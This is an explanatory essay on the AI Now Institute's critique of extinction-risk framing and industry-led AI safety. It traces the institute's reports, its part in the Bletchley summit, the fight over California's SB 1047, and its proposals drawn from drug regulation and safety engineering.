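# The AI Now Institute's critique of existential-risk framing and industry-led AI safety

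## From algorithmic accountability to "Confronting Tech Power", 2017 to April 2023

The AI Now Institute is a non-profit policy research organisation in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the industry behind it. It began at New York University in 2017 and became known for its work on biased software, facial recognition and the surveillance of workers. Since 2023 it has also persistently criticised an approach to AI that treats human extinction as the greatest danger and relies on the leading AI companies for much of the work of preventing it. It argues that talk of extinction and the companies' own safety programmes strengthen the companies they were meant to restrain.

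This dispute involves two fields with different vocabularies. AI Now comes out of algorithmic accountability, the effort to make those who build or use automated decision systems answer for errors, bias and other harms. That field's best-known tool is the algorithmic audit, an examination of an automated system, by its maker or an outsider, for bias, error or breach of a standard. The other field, AI safety, developed around existential risk (x-risk), the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Many AI safety researchers work on alignment, making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. They tend to worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary.

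Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the industry they should restrain. AI Now uses "concentration of power" to mean the control of data, computing power, capital and political influence by a few technology firms. The burden of proof determines whether a company must show that its product is safe or the public must show that it does harm. AI Now later also borrowed from safety engineering, a discipline used in aviation and nuclear power, in which engineers must show before a system is used that its risk of harming people is acceptably low. They work with a risk threshold, a level of risk above which nobody may use the system.

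### From university institute to the FTC

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched the institute on 15 November 2017. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, Crawford was also a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker led a research group at Google. At the time, Crawford spoke of AI's "extraordinary potential upsides" for energy use and the climate, but added that "the introduction of new and powerful tools is deeply connected to power".

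According to Digital Watch's *Researchers call for more accountability in AI systems*, AI Now used its 2017 report to urge agencies in fields such as criminal justice and welfare to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, and to open the systems they did use to public auditing, testing and review. The following April, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) laid out a procedure for public agencies, modeled on environmental impact assessments. An agency would review a system before acquiring it, disclose it, take public comments, leave a period for legal challenge, and renew the assessment later. In a passage quoted in StatsChat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Reisman and colleagues warn that such assessments "will not solve all of the problems" of automated decisions.

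Other recommendations were tougher. AI Now Institute's *Let’s begin with better regulation, protecting workers* reproduces a list that would have existing agencies oversee, audit and monitor AI, each in its own domain, with the US aviation and road-safety regulators as examples. On this view, a general "national AI safety body" would lack the expertise each sector needs. The Next Web reported that by 2019 the institute wanted a ban on affect recognition (software that claims to read people's emotions) in important decisions and a halt to facial recognition in sensitive settings.

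In November 2021 Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, appointed three of AI Now's leaders, Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, as senior advisors on AI. Kak was a lawyer who directed the institute's global policy work, and Myers West was a research scholar who studied platforms and labour. The FTC placed all three in an informal AI Strategy Group. AI Now became an independent organisation in mid-2022 and says it accepts no money from corporate donors.

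Kak and Myers West were in their last month at the agency when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They took charge of AI Now in January 2023, Kak as executive director and Myers West as managing director. News items on AI Now's website still used those titles in February 2024, but the two accepted an award as co-directors on 4 April and signed a statement in May as co-executive directors, the title they still hold.

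In *AI Now Speech at CAIDP 2024 AI Policy Awards*, Kak and Myers West said they had left the FTC convinced that concentration of power should drive all their advocacy, because reformers who ignored it were "pushing the same ball up the same hill". They also complained of a cycle in which critics must keep producing "new evidence" while their opponents bring capital and grand stories. Audits are one way of producing such evidence, and the complaint partly explains what the institute did next.

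### The argument of the Landscape report

On 11 April 2023 AI Now published its first big statement under the new leadership, *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023). The report listed reforms worth fighting for and popular ones that campaigners should drop.

In the executive summary, the AI Now Institute treats AI as a composite of data, algorithmic models and large-scale computing power, and concludes: "There is no AI without Big Tech." It argues that large firms have three advantages. First, they hold the most behavioural data, which they gather through surveillance and add to by buying other companies. Second, they own the computing infrastructure, so AI start-ups, which the institute calls "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", rent their servers and compete to be bought by them. Third, they have a geopolitical advantage, because when politicians describe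 AI as a race between the United States and China, they make the companies look like national assets that policy may boost but must never restrain.

The support for these claims is uneven, and it is strongest for computing power. The summary cites reports that Microsoft was rationing servers among its own AI teams, and that it had threatened to cut off Bing search data from customers who built rivals to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The cost figures in the chapter on large models are weaker evidence. The chapter puts the cost of running ChatGPT at about $3 million a month, based on a rough estimate on Twitter, and the cost of the computing to train PaLM, a Google model, at $20 million. A well-funded start-up could pay that. Ownership of the cloud is a stronger argument, and OpenAI, the company behind the boom, did depend on Microsoft's investment. The claim about a data advantage fits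 large models least well, since by the chapter's own account their training text often comes from scraping websites.

From the diagnosis Kak and Myers West draw four strategic priorities:

1. Make companies demonstrate that they are not doing harm, so that the public and regulators no longer have to find the harm afterwards.
2. Break down the silos between policy areas. Privacy law can act as AI policy, as when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in March 2023. It can also backfire: they argue that Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to limit tracking by third parties, would weaken Google's competitors and leave Google's own data collection stronger.
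3. Notice when industry has co-opted a policy and hollowed it out, and change strategy.
4. Look beyond legislation, to worker organising and even shareholder votes. One example is an order of nuns, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, who used shareholder proposals to seek a ban on Microsoft's sale of facial recognition to governments.

The demand about the burden of proof matters most for what came later. The AI Now Institute argues for it by analogy with finance. Large financial firms affect the whole economy in ways nobody can predict in detail, and according to the summary, several crises have led to wide agreement that these firms must show they are mitigating harm. AI Now also briefly mentions food and medicine, where producers already bear this burden, and it later developed the point into a full comparison with drug approval. It would prohibit some uses of AI whatever a company could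 show. Its main example is emotion recognition at work, which it rejects because the science is poor and because employers have no business inferring what their staff feel.

How much a company would have to prove is less clear, because the standard changes. The priority as first stated requires proof of no harm. A few paragraphs later, firms must "demonstrate their compliance with the law", which is much easier, and further down they must show that a product is fit for release. A regulator could enforce the second standard now, but nobody can prove that an AI model, or any other product, is completely harmless.

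### Large models and the developer's duties

The chapter on large models applies this thinking to systems like GPT-4. The AI Now Institute uses the chapter's key phrase, "pathologies of scale", for problems that come with size itself: only a few firms can afford to build the models, and the models bring discrimination, privacy and security weaknesses, and environmental damage. Much of this comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, which warned that language models stitch words together without reference to meaning and absorb the dominant views in their training text. According to the chapter, Google forced out Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell, the co-leads of its Ethical AI team, over the paper.

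At the time, European legislators were debating whether the AI Act, the EU's planned general law on AI, should bind the developers of general-purpose models or only the businesses that use them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had largely exempted developers. Ten industry associations wanted to keep that exemption and warned that liability would hurt open-source development. The AI Now Institute gives two reasons for putting duties on developers. First, their choices about data and design determine many of the harms that appear later, including bias, and a business that licenses the finished model cannot undo those choices. Second, developers earn the licence fees.

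Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, whom the chapter cites, had argued the opposite. He wrote that designing a general model well does not guarantee that its many possible uses will be safe, or settle whether anyone should build a particular application. That is true, but it is a reason to regulate users as well as developers, and the chapter says each should have its own duties at different stages. This part of the report has little to do with bias in particular, so someone who fears that a model will help build weapons or escape control has the same reason to want scrutiny during development.

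### Why displace audits?

Although the AI Now Institute comes from the accountability field and has a record of asking for audits, it now recommends that governments "displace audits as the primary policy response to harmful AI". In its accountability chapter, the institute groups audits with impact assessments and researchers' access to company data, and argues that all of them prescribe a procedure but set no substantive requirements. They usually test a system at the technical level, outside the setting where people use it, and they do not address the business model.

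One objection is that nobody has settled what an audit should test for. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to audit for "systemic risks", a phrase so broad that auditors can choose the least threatening questions. The accounting firm Deloitte had already proposed to apply its own methods. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook, because its harms were too diffuse for any audit template.

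Another concern is that when outside researchers must find the harm, the burden falls on the poorest party, and the company decides which researchers get access. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. Internal teams are just as vulnerable. The chapter notes that Twitter eliminated its ethics team after Elon Musk took over and that Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

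The political objection is the strongest, and Washington State is the example. As campaigners pressed for bans on facial recognition, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began to say they supported it. Washington then passed a facial recognition law with Microsoft's backing. The law required audits and consultation with stakeholders, while many advocates had been asking for a ban on police use. The AI Now Institute sees this as the pattern to watch for, in which a company endorses a mild measure to undercut a bolder one. A single law cannot establish that pattern, but this one is good evidence that a company will back audits when the alternative is a ban. The report offers no evidence on whether Washington's legislators would have passed a ban without the softer option.

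In the same chapter, the AI Now Institute concedes that third-party audits, done by people with no contract with the company, "have been pivotal in galvanizing advocacy". Its examples include Gender Shades, a 2018 MIT project that exposed biased performance in commercial facial analysis software, and the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of risk scores for criminal defendants. Campaigners would have found it much harder to argue for bans without findings like these.

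The chapter's argument also has a logical problem. If a company must show that its product is fit for release, somebody has to test the product, and somebody outside the company has to check the test. Without that audit, the company only has to declare that its product is safe. And if nobody agrees on what counts as harm, as the chapter complains, a company will have as much trouble proving safety as an auditor will have disproving it. Only outright bans avoid this difficulty. The regulators' inspections that the chapter praises, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago's ranking algorithm, are also audits, with a clear legal standard and the power to punish. Two months later, *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023), from Data & Society, another New York research institute, took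 roughly this position. It discussed the uses and limits of audits and assessments alongside the regulation they need around them.

AI Now does not really deny any of this. The executive summary allows that, in an ideal world, transparency measures would sit alongside firm prohibitions. The disagreement is over whether such measures should be "primary", which is a question of political tactics because it depends on whether a legislature that has passed an audit law will go on to do anything harder. AI Now reasonably suspects that it will not, and has a few cases to support this.

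### What the report says about existential risk

"Confronting Tech Power", the 2023 report, contains very little of the attack on the extinction debate for which the AI Now Institute later became known. In the executive summary, the institute wants AI treated as something at work in the present, "not as a philosophical futurist exercise", and regrets that the new hype is drawing energy toward "far-off hypotheticals and away from the task at hand". These remarks object to where attention is going, but do not argue that the hypotheticals are false or improbable.

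The chapter on large models goes slightly further. The AI Now Institute writes that both excitement and anxiety "reinforce the notion that these models are 'foundational'". A footnote gives as an example the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Another footnote cites the same organisation's definition of general-purpose AI without criticism. The chapter describes AGI as a "fuzzy term" with an air of science fiction. The word "existential" occurs twice, both times about the concerns in the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. The accountability chapter does not mention extinction, AGI or the letter, and it uses "safety" to mean the ordinary safety of a company's products.

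In its chapter on large models, the AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI cited "competitive and safety concerns" when it declined to disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training method. The chapter treats this as a documentation issue and does not develop the point that a firm was using safety as a reason to tell outsiders less.

Myers West came closer to combining the two complaints in a 2023 interview about the Senate's plans for AI, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Big Tech moves fast. DC doesn’t*. She said "fear-mongering about future AI harms" could distract from what lawmakers can do now, and called audits "a fairly weak foundation" for legislation. The Landscape report had already argued that companies embrace mild reforms to head off strong ones and should not judge their own products. But it did not apply those premises to AI companies' own safety work, which AI Now attacked directly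 only later.

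## The public dispute over extinction risk, March to November 2023

### The pause letter and Altman's tour

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) write in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that the letter also angered researchers who were already working on AI's harms and thought it neglected those harms in favour of speculation.

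Myers West, one of these critics, said on behalf of the AI Now Institute that the letter missed much of what was wrong with the industry: Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the American market, large numbers of creative workers might lose their jobs, and companies were overhyping their products. The letter's focus on hypothetical risks, she said, "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Her complaint makes more sense as a point about existing legal powers, since the FTC already had powers over false advertising and monopoly, while no American agency had clear authority to order a pause. It is otherwise a slightly odd complaint about a letter that asked for a halt, because six months without training would probably have hurt the big companies more than anything regulators were doing to them.

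In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate and then toured world capitals. He wanted an international body for AI like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Myers West said in AI Now Institute's *OpenAI's Altman wants international body akin to nuclear watchdog IAEA* that the Senate hearing did not sound "oriented around accountability". In AI Now Institute's *The Senate is getting a crash course on how to regulate AI*, she also found it ironic that the people voicing concern about harm were rushing the systems responsible for it into commercial use. During Altman's tour, she told The Verge, in a comment the AI Now Institute reposted, that people like him "position accountability right out into the future". She wanted to talk about faulty predictive policing, racially biased facial recognition and misinformation.

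On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement proposed no policy, so it gave AI Now, a policy institute, little to respond to. Myers West's remarks from this period are more about Altman and his reception in Washington than about the statement.

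### Bletchley Park

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The aim, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), was to agree on next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Kak attended as one of three civil society representatives, according to the AI Now Institute. On the second day she spoke to government leaders and company executives.

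In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) said her "one simple point" was that the world risked entrenching a few private companies' dominance over the economy and social institutions. She traced that dominance to the same advantages the Landscape report had, and blamed regulators for acting too late. She objected that people at the summit talked as if larger scale led inevitably to greater capability. She said the push for scale raises demand for things few firms control: Nvidia's chips, the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and proprietary data. She called the resulting concentration bad for innovation, national security and democracy, said it was deepening global inequality, and cited financial regulators' warnings about single points of failure.

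She did not mention extinction in the speech. She saw momentum on competition policy outside the summit. President Biden's recent executive order encouraged the FTC to consider rules on competition in AI, federal procurement guidance addressed the same concern, and Britain's competition authority had reported on large language models. But she was one of "woefully few" civil society voices at the summit, and she hoped the next ones, in Korea and France, would be broader and "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power".

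Before it, Kak had reacted to the prime minister's announcement that companies would agree to testing before release. She welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but called a voluntary agreement fragile until legislators wrote it into law. She asked why a developer would change a product in ways that hurt its profits, and whether the evaluators would have enough money, access and legal protection to be independent. She wanted enforceable consequences for whatever the evaluators found, and she wanted companies to show that they had dealt with the risks and complied with existing law before releasing a system widely. She also asked "safety for whom?" and what would happen to systems already on the market. Citing Vice President Kamala Harris, she said that losing health coverage, or going to prison because of a facial recognition error, is existential for the person concerned.

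In April, AI Now had wanted audits to stop being the main response to harmful AI. Here Kak came close to describing a good audit, with independent auditors and penalties.

She criticized the summit itself more harshly. In a comment that the AI Now Institute reposted, she said there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation" and that letting industry set the tone would produce "regulation that further entrenches industry interests".

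The AI Now Institute also signed a civil society communiqué with the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology and others. The signatories asked governments to enforce existing laws first and then add new ones, including rules on independent testing at every stage of development, legal liability, and sanctions. They said any new national or international institute should study AI where people use it and ask whether AI is the right tool at all. They also said it should be free of industry influence, because companies cannot "assign and mark their own homework", and should not let the need for more research delay protections that the evidence already justifies.

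The communiqué in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) is more conciliatory than the Institute's introduction to it, which presents it as a call to regulate established harms instead of focusing narrowly on frontier models. Its signatories call action on present harms "critical groundwork" for risks that may come later, and they include the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. The same month, Kak and Myers West (2023) complained in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, an article for The Atlantic, that discussions of AI were often far removed from its actual uses and from the people it was already hurting.

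### Does attention to extinction crowd out present harms?

AI Now's statements make three complaints without separating them, though each needs different evidence. The first is that focusing on a future catastrophe distracts from present harm. The second is that companies avoid answering for their products by deferring accountability to the future. The third is that governments that treat companies as the experts on risk end up with rules that entrench those companies.

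The distraction claim depends on attention being scarce and on extinction risk taking attention that would otherwise go to problems such as biased software. It also depends on an unstated premise that extinction deserves less attention than it gets. Someone who thinks there is a serious chance of AI killing everyone will not regard work on preventing it as a distraction. Bristow and colleagues identify this disagreement about likelihood as a root of the dispute. People who work on alignment generally expect that autonomous systems beyond human control will eventually be possible, while their critics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The argument over whether resources are zero-sum follows from that disagreement. AI Now called the risks hypothetical, which does not settle how likely they are.

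The part about scarce attention is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about existential threats, each with its opening text. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Across the studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

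The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. One result favours the distraction claim. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction for the number of tests this just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third study found no significant effect, and its estimate of 0.11 points was in the opposite direction. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

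This is good evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But five headlines are much less exposure than a year of news, and people filling in rating scales can worry about everything at once, while legislators have to choose which bills to spend their time on. Myers West's complaint was about regulation and enforcement. Extinction also may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested campaign messages, argue that it has not produced sustained mobilisation and that people respond more to nearer harms such as job losses and damage to mental health.

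California offers a rough test of how legislators spend their time. In 2024 they considered SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and AB 2930, which would have outlawed discriminatory AI in housing, finance, health care and other sectors. They passed SB 1047, but AB 2930's author withdrew it after a committee narrowed it to employment. In KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute complains that legislators focused too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination.

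KQED also reports a simpler explanation than distraction, which is industry opposition. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against both bills, and AB 2930 had nearly 100 further opponents from other industries, including Pfizer and the dating company Bumble. Legislators still took up bills on election deepfakes, AI-generated child abuse images and government use of generative AI. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed SB 1047 and, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, said he had signed 17 laws on generative AI in 30 days. Concern about catastrophe did not crowd out all other AI legislation, though nobody can know whether AB 2930 would have survived in a year without SB 1047.

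Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reach a similar view of national politics. They note that Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and that funding for AI ethics groups continued. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is not a neutral party, but Kak's own list of hopeful developments at Bletchley supports the point. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning bias out of training data, for example, may do nothing about loss of control. They defend the summit's focus by comparing it to a climate summit, which naturally puts global warming ahead of local air pollution. That comparison may explain the agenda, but not why so few civil society groups attended.

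### Accountability in the future

The deferral claim is about how companies behave. It holds only if executives locate the danger in systems nobody has built, the oversight they ask for would apply only to those systems, and their current products escape scrutiny in the meantime. The relevant evidence is whether companies accept obligations for products they already sell, and how they react when a legislature offers them the regulation they said they wanted.

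Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies consistently talk about the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. This is weak evidence, since a company can fix an embarrassing product without accepting a legal duty. A better example is Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, who said current problems deserved full attention and doubted futuristic predictions. So at least one large company was making the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues add that scaring policymakers would be a risky way to avoid regulation.

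The dispute over SB 1047 mostly supports Myers West's argument. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) describes how companies whose leaders had warned of catastrophe and called for regulation found reasons to wait once a bill was proposed. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government. TechNet, a trade group whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, wanted California to wait for federal standards, though Congress was not close to passing a law to set them.

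People who fear extinction but do not run AI companies have a different motive for talking about future systems. They want duties in place before anyone builds those systems. Wiener made this argument in WMEX's *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California* (2024), a report from ABC News, saying that with extreme hazards it is "far preferable to put protections in place before those risks occur". His bill left existing products alone because it covered only models larger and more expensive than any then known. An opponent of deferral could reasonably object to that threshold, but the bill would have made companies answerable for their next models, which they resisted.

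### Capture and the fight over SB 1047

The more serious charge is capture, the claim that the rules will suit the incumbents because governments treat company executives as the main experts on AI risk and those executives have a commercial interest in the answer. In the AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, Myers West says that executives such as Google's former chief Eric Schmidt encourage the belief that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand, a "convenient narrative" that shifts accountability to the industry. The Bletchley communiqué also connects expertise with power in this way.

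Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives dominate policy discussions in many industries because they have money and power, and that tobacco and energy companies did so while downplaying risks. This explains the source of the executives' influence but does not make it any smaller. The relevant evidence would be who writes the rules, which companies support them, and whether the costs fall on incumbents or their rivals.

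By this test, SB 1047 counts against the view that the big companies want catastrophic-risk regulation. As Lovely describes the bill, a developer would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a covered model would not cause a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage, and be able to shut the model down in an emergency. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, so nearly all start-ups would have been exempt. It would not have set up a licensing regime, which incumbents might have used to keep newcomers out. The burden would have fallen on the richest developers, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents. Anthropic and Elon Musk gave the bill cautious support.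 The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hardest against it.

Myers West was fairly positive when Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. In the AI Now Institute's *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California*, she welcomed its focus on "addressing and mitigating harms before they go into the market". She added that it did not address many present risks, such as bias in algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets health care. Wiener replied, according to WMEX, that other California bills dealt with some of those harms and that no single bill could solve every problem.

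The industry most disliked the provisions she had praised. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that opponents concentrated on the testing requirements and other safety provisions. Anthropic sent a letter offering to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Its main request was to replace enforcement before any harm with safety plans that developers would design themselves, backed by liability after a catastrophe. In August Wiener dropped the planned state agency and much of the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred. Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* blames the technology lobby for turning "a watchdog into a lapdog".

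The history of SB 1047 rules out a simple version of the capture claim but supports a better one. The companies willingly promised voluntary tests at Bletchley, but most of them fought a law that would have made safety measures compulsory. AI Now's 2023 Landscape report had described the same behaviour, using Washington State's facial recognition law as its example. The companies did not need fear of extinction to act this way, and opponents of SB 1047 even used that fear as an argument against the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, objected that it was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks".

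According to Axios, Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it applied strict standards to large systems regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. The Bletchley signatories had also wanted AI examined in context, but in addition to testing during development. Senator Scott Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, wrote some of the leading developers' own practices into law. Wiener's office said that it "codifies these voluntary commitments". A critic could call this capture, since the companies had designed the practices, but it is also part of what Kak asked for at Bletchley, when she said that voluntary testing needed the force of law.

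Many of the people who fear extinction would agree with her about the companies. The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (August 2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, Aguirre (2024), the head of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* that the companies' lobbying showed they believed "they should play by their own rules and be accountable to no one". Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech" in its *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024).

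Bristow and colleagues find the same overlap more generally. Both camps tend to think technology companies do not take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies, including impact assessments and stronger regulation. But their priorities differ. People in AI ethics give more weight to those who already carry the heaviest burdens, while people in alignment give more weight to the greatest number of people, including future generations. Even the original, stronger version of SB 1047 would not have addressed a cheap algorithm that underpays warehouse workers.

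## AI Now's own account of safety, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 AI Now demanded that companies prove their products were fit for release, but it did not explain what that proof would involve. From 2024 it looked for an answer in drug regulation and safety engineering, two fields where companies already have to provide such proof.

Much of the engineering in AI Now's account of safety comes from Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist. According to Democracy Now!'s 2026 broadcast interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she worked as a safety engineer in nuclear power, defence and aviation before joining OpenAI, where she tried to help create its first safety frameworks. She left OpenAI in 2021, according to a New York Times article excerpted on the institute's website.

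Khlaaf uses "safety" as engineers do. A system is safe if the risk of it harming people, the environment or other things worth protecting is low enough for society to tolerate. AI companies more often use the word for alignment, or for limits on what a model can do. In August 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied companies' policies for its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Every policy it studied relied on "capability thresholds", such as the ability to help develop biological weapons or to replicate without human help. A company tests whether a model is approaching one of these thresholds and, if it is, adds security and restrictions.

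Suppose an army uses a language model to translate intercepted messages. An alignment researcher would ask whether the model aims to translate faithfully, and a company's evaluators would ask whether it could help someone build a weapon. A safety engineer would ask how often it mistranslates and what happens to people when it does. A model could satisfy the researcher and the evaluators and still mistranslate often enough to get people killed.

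### Approval before sale

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and how much of that process would work for AI. Before a company can sell a new prescription drug, it must show the FDA that the drug is safe and works. The company and the agency agree on "end points", the measurable results that count as success in a trial. They may accept a substitute that appears sooner, such as a shrinking tumour instead of a long remission. The FDA then weighs the drug's benefits against its risks and can refuse approval.

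The institute thinks a regulator's most important power is refusing to let a product go on sale. A large technology company can treat a fine as a routine expense, but a drug company earns nothing from a drug it cannot market. The FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. AI regulators mostly start at that weaker stage, after a journalist or whistleblower has found the harm.

The study also explains why the institute distrusts red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The company chooses the methods and metrics, outsiders see little of the process, and the testers look for risks without establishing that the product works. The FDA's insistence on efficacy is probably the most useful thing AI Now borrowed. It corrects a weakness in the 2023 demand for proof of no harm, because no medicine is harmless and the FDA instead weighs a drug's harms against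 its benefits. A regulator needs good evidence of the benefits to do this, and the institute says AI companies have not supplied it.

The institute acknowledges that the analogy fails in several places. A drug is a fixed object with a stated purpose, while AI systems change after release. Nobody can test a base model (the general model on which other companies build products) for safety and efficacy in uses that nobody has thought of yet. The institute suggests that financial regulators' treatment of systemic risk may be a better guide for such models, with documentation of the training data as a minimum. It is also unclear which companies belong to the AI market, since counting those that build systems for internal use would include Walmart. The buyer of an AI system is often not the person at risk from it. For example, an employer buys hiring software, and the applicant may not know that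 it exists.

The FDA has its own problems with independence. Company fees pay for 65 percent of its work, by one 2022 estimate. Kak and Myers West also admit in their introduction that its hurdles hinder competition between firms, which is awkward for an institute whose main complaint is concentration of power. Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and Microsoft had lobbied for licences too. The institute asks whether licensing would favour incumbents but does not answer, and it takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

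### Military AI

In *Safety and War*, published in June 2024, the AI Now Institute had already criticized people in AI safety for their silence about warfare, where Israel was using systems such as Lavender and Gospel to select targets in Gaza. Nobody had published evaluations of these systems. The institute asked whether they were "fit for use", meaning that they met defined measures and thresholds, and argued that the lack of evidence supported a moratorium on military AI until someone supplied that evidence. This applies the 2023 burden of proof to armies. It would be much harder to enforce than drug approval, because no independent agency has the power to stop a supplier from selling to an army.

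That October, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that US policymakers were guarding against the wrong military danger. Policymakers worried that AI would help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so President Biden's executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Almost no model had crossed that threshold, and the rule did not cover smaller models that armies could use for surveillance and targeting.

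The paper focuses mainly on personal data. Companies train commercial models on information about civilians that they scrape from the web or buy from brokers, and an army can use the same information to find people. Keeping a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secret does not solve this, because attackers can recover some training data by querying the model. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that policymakers may have to keep personal data out of training and separate military systems from commercial models altogether.

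They are right that a rule about computing power is a poor way to control how armies use AI. Their evidence that commercial models were already choosing targets is weaker. The paper acknowledges that Lavender and Gospel are not models of this kind, and several of its other examples are proposals or contractors' advertising. Better evidence came in 2025, when the Associated Press reported that Israel was using such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications.

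### Who decides how safe is safe enough

In April 2025 came the fullest statement of the theory, by Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. A society has a risk tolerance, the amount of harm it will put up with from a technology, and its risk thresholds follow from that. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of 1 death per 10,000 people per year, about the risk of routine living, and a far lower target for designers. (The paper gives this target as both 1 in 100 million and 0.1 deaths per million, which is ten times higher.)

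In Starr's view, experts in a democracy only estimate the risk, while elected representatives and regulators decide how much risk is acceptable, taking account of public attitudes. He regarded experts making that decision themselves as a sign of autocracy. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular aircraft design against airworthiness requirements, and there is no certificate for vehicles in general. Once a threshold is set, the maker must show that its system meets it, often with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting.

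Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies took over this process because no public body had set thresholds for AI. They give three examples of what they call "safety revisionism":

- Companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability.
- Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to produce a target, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target already set.
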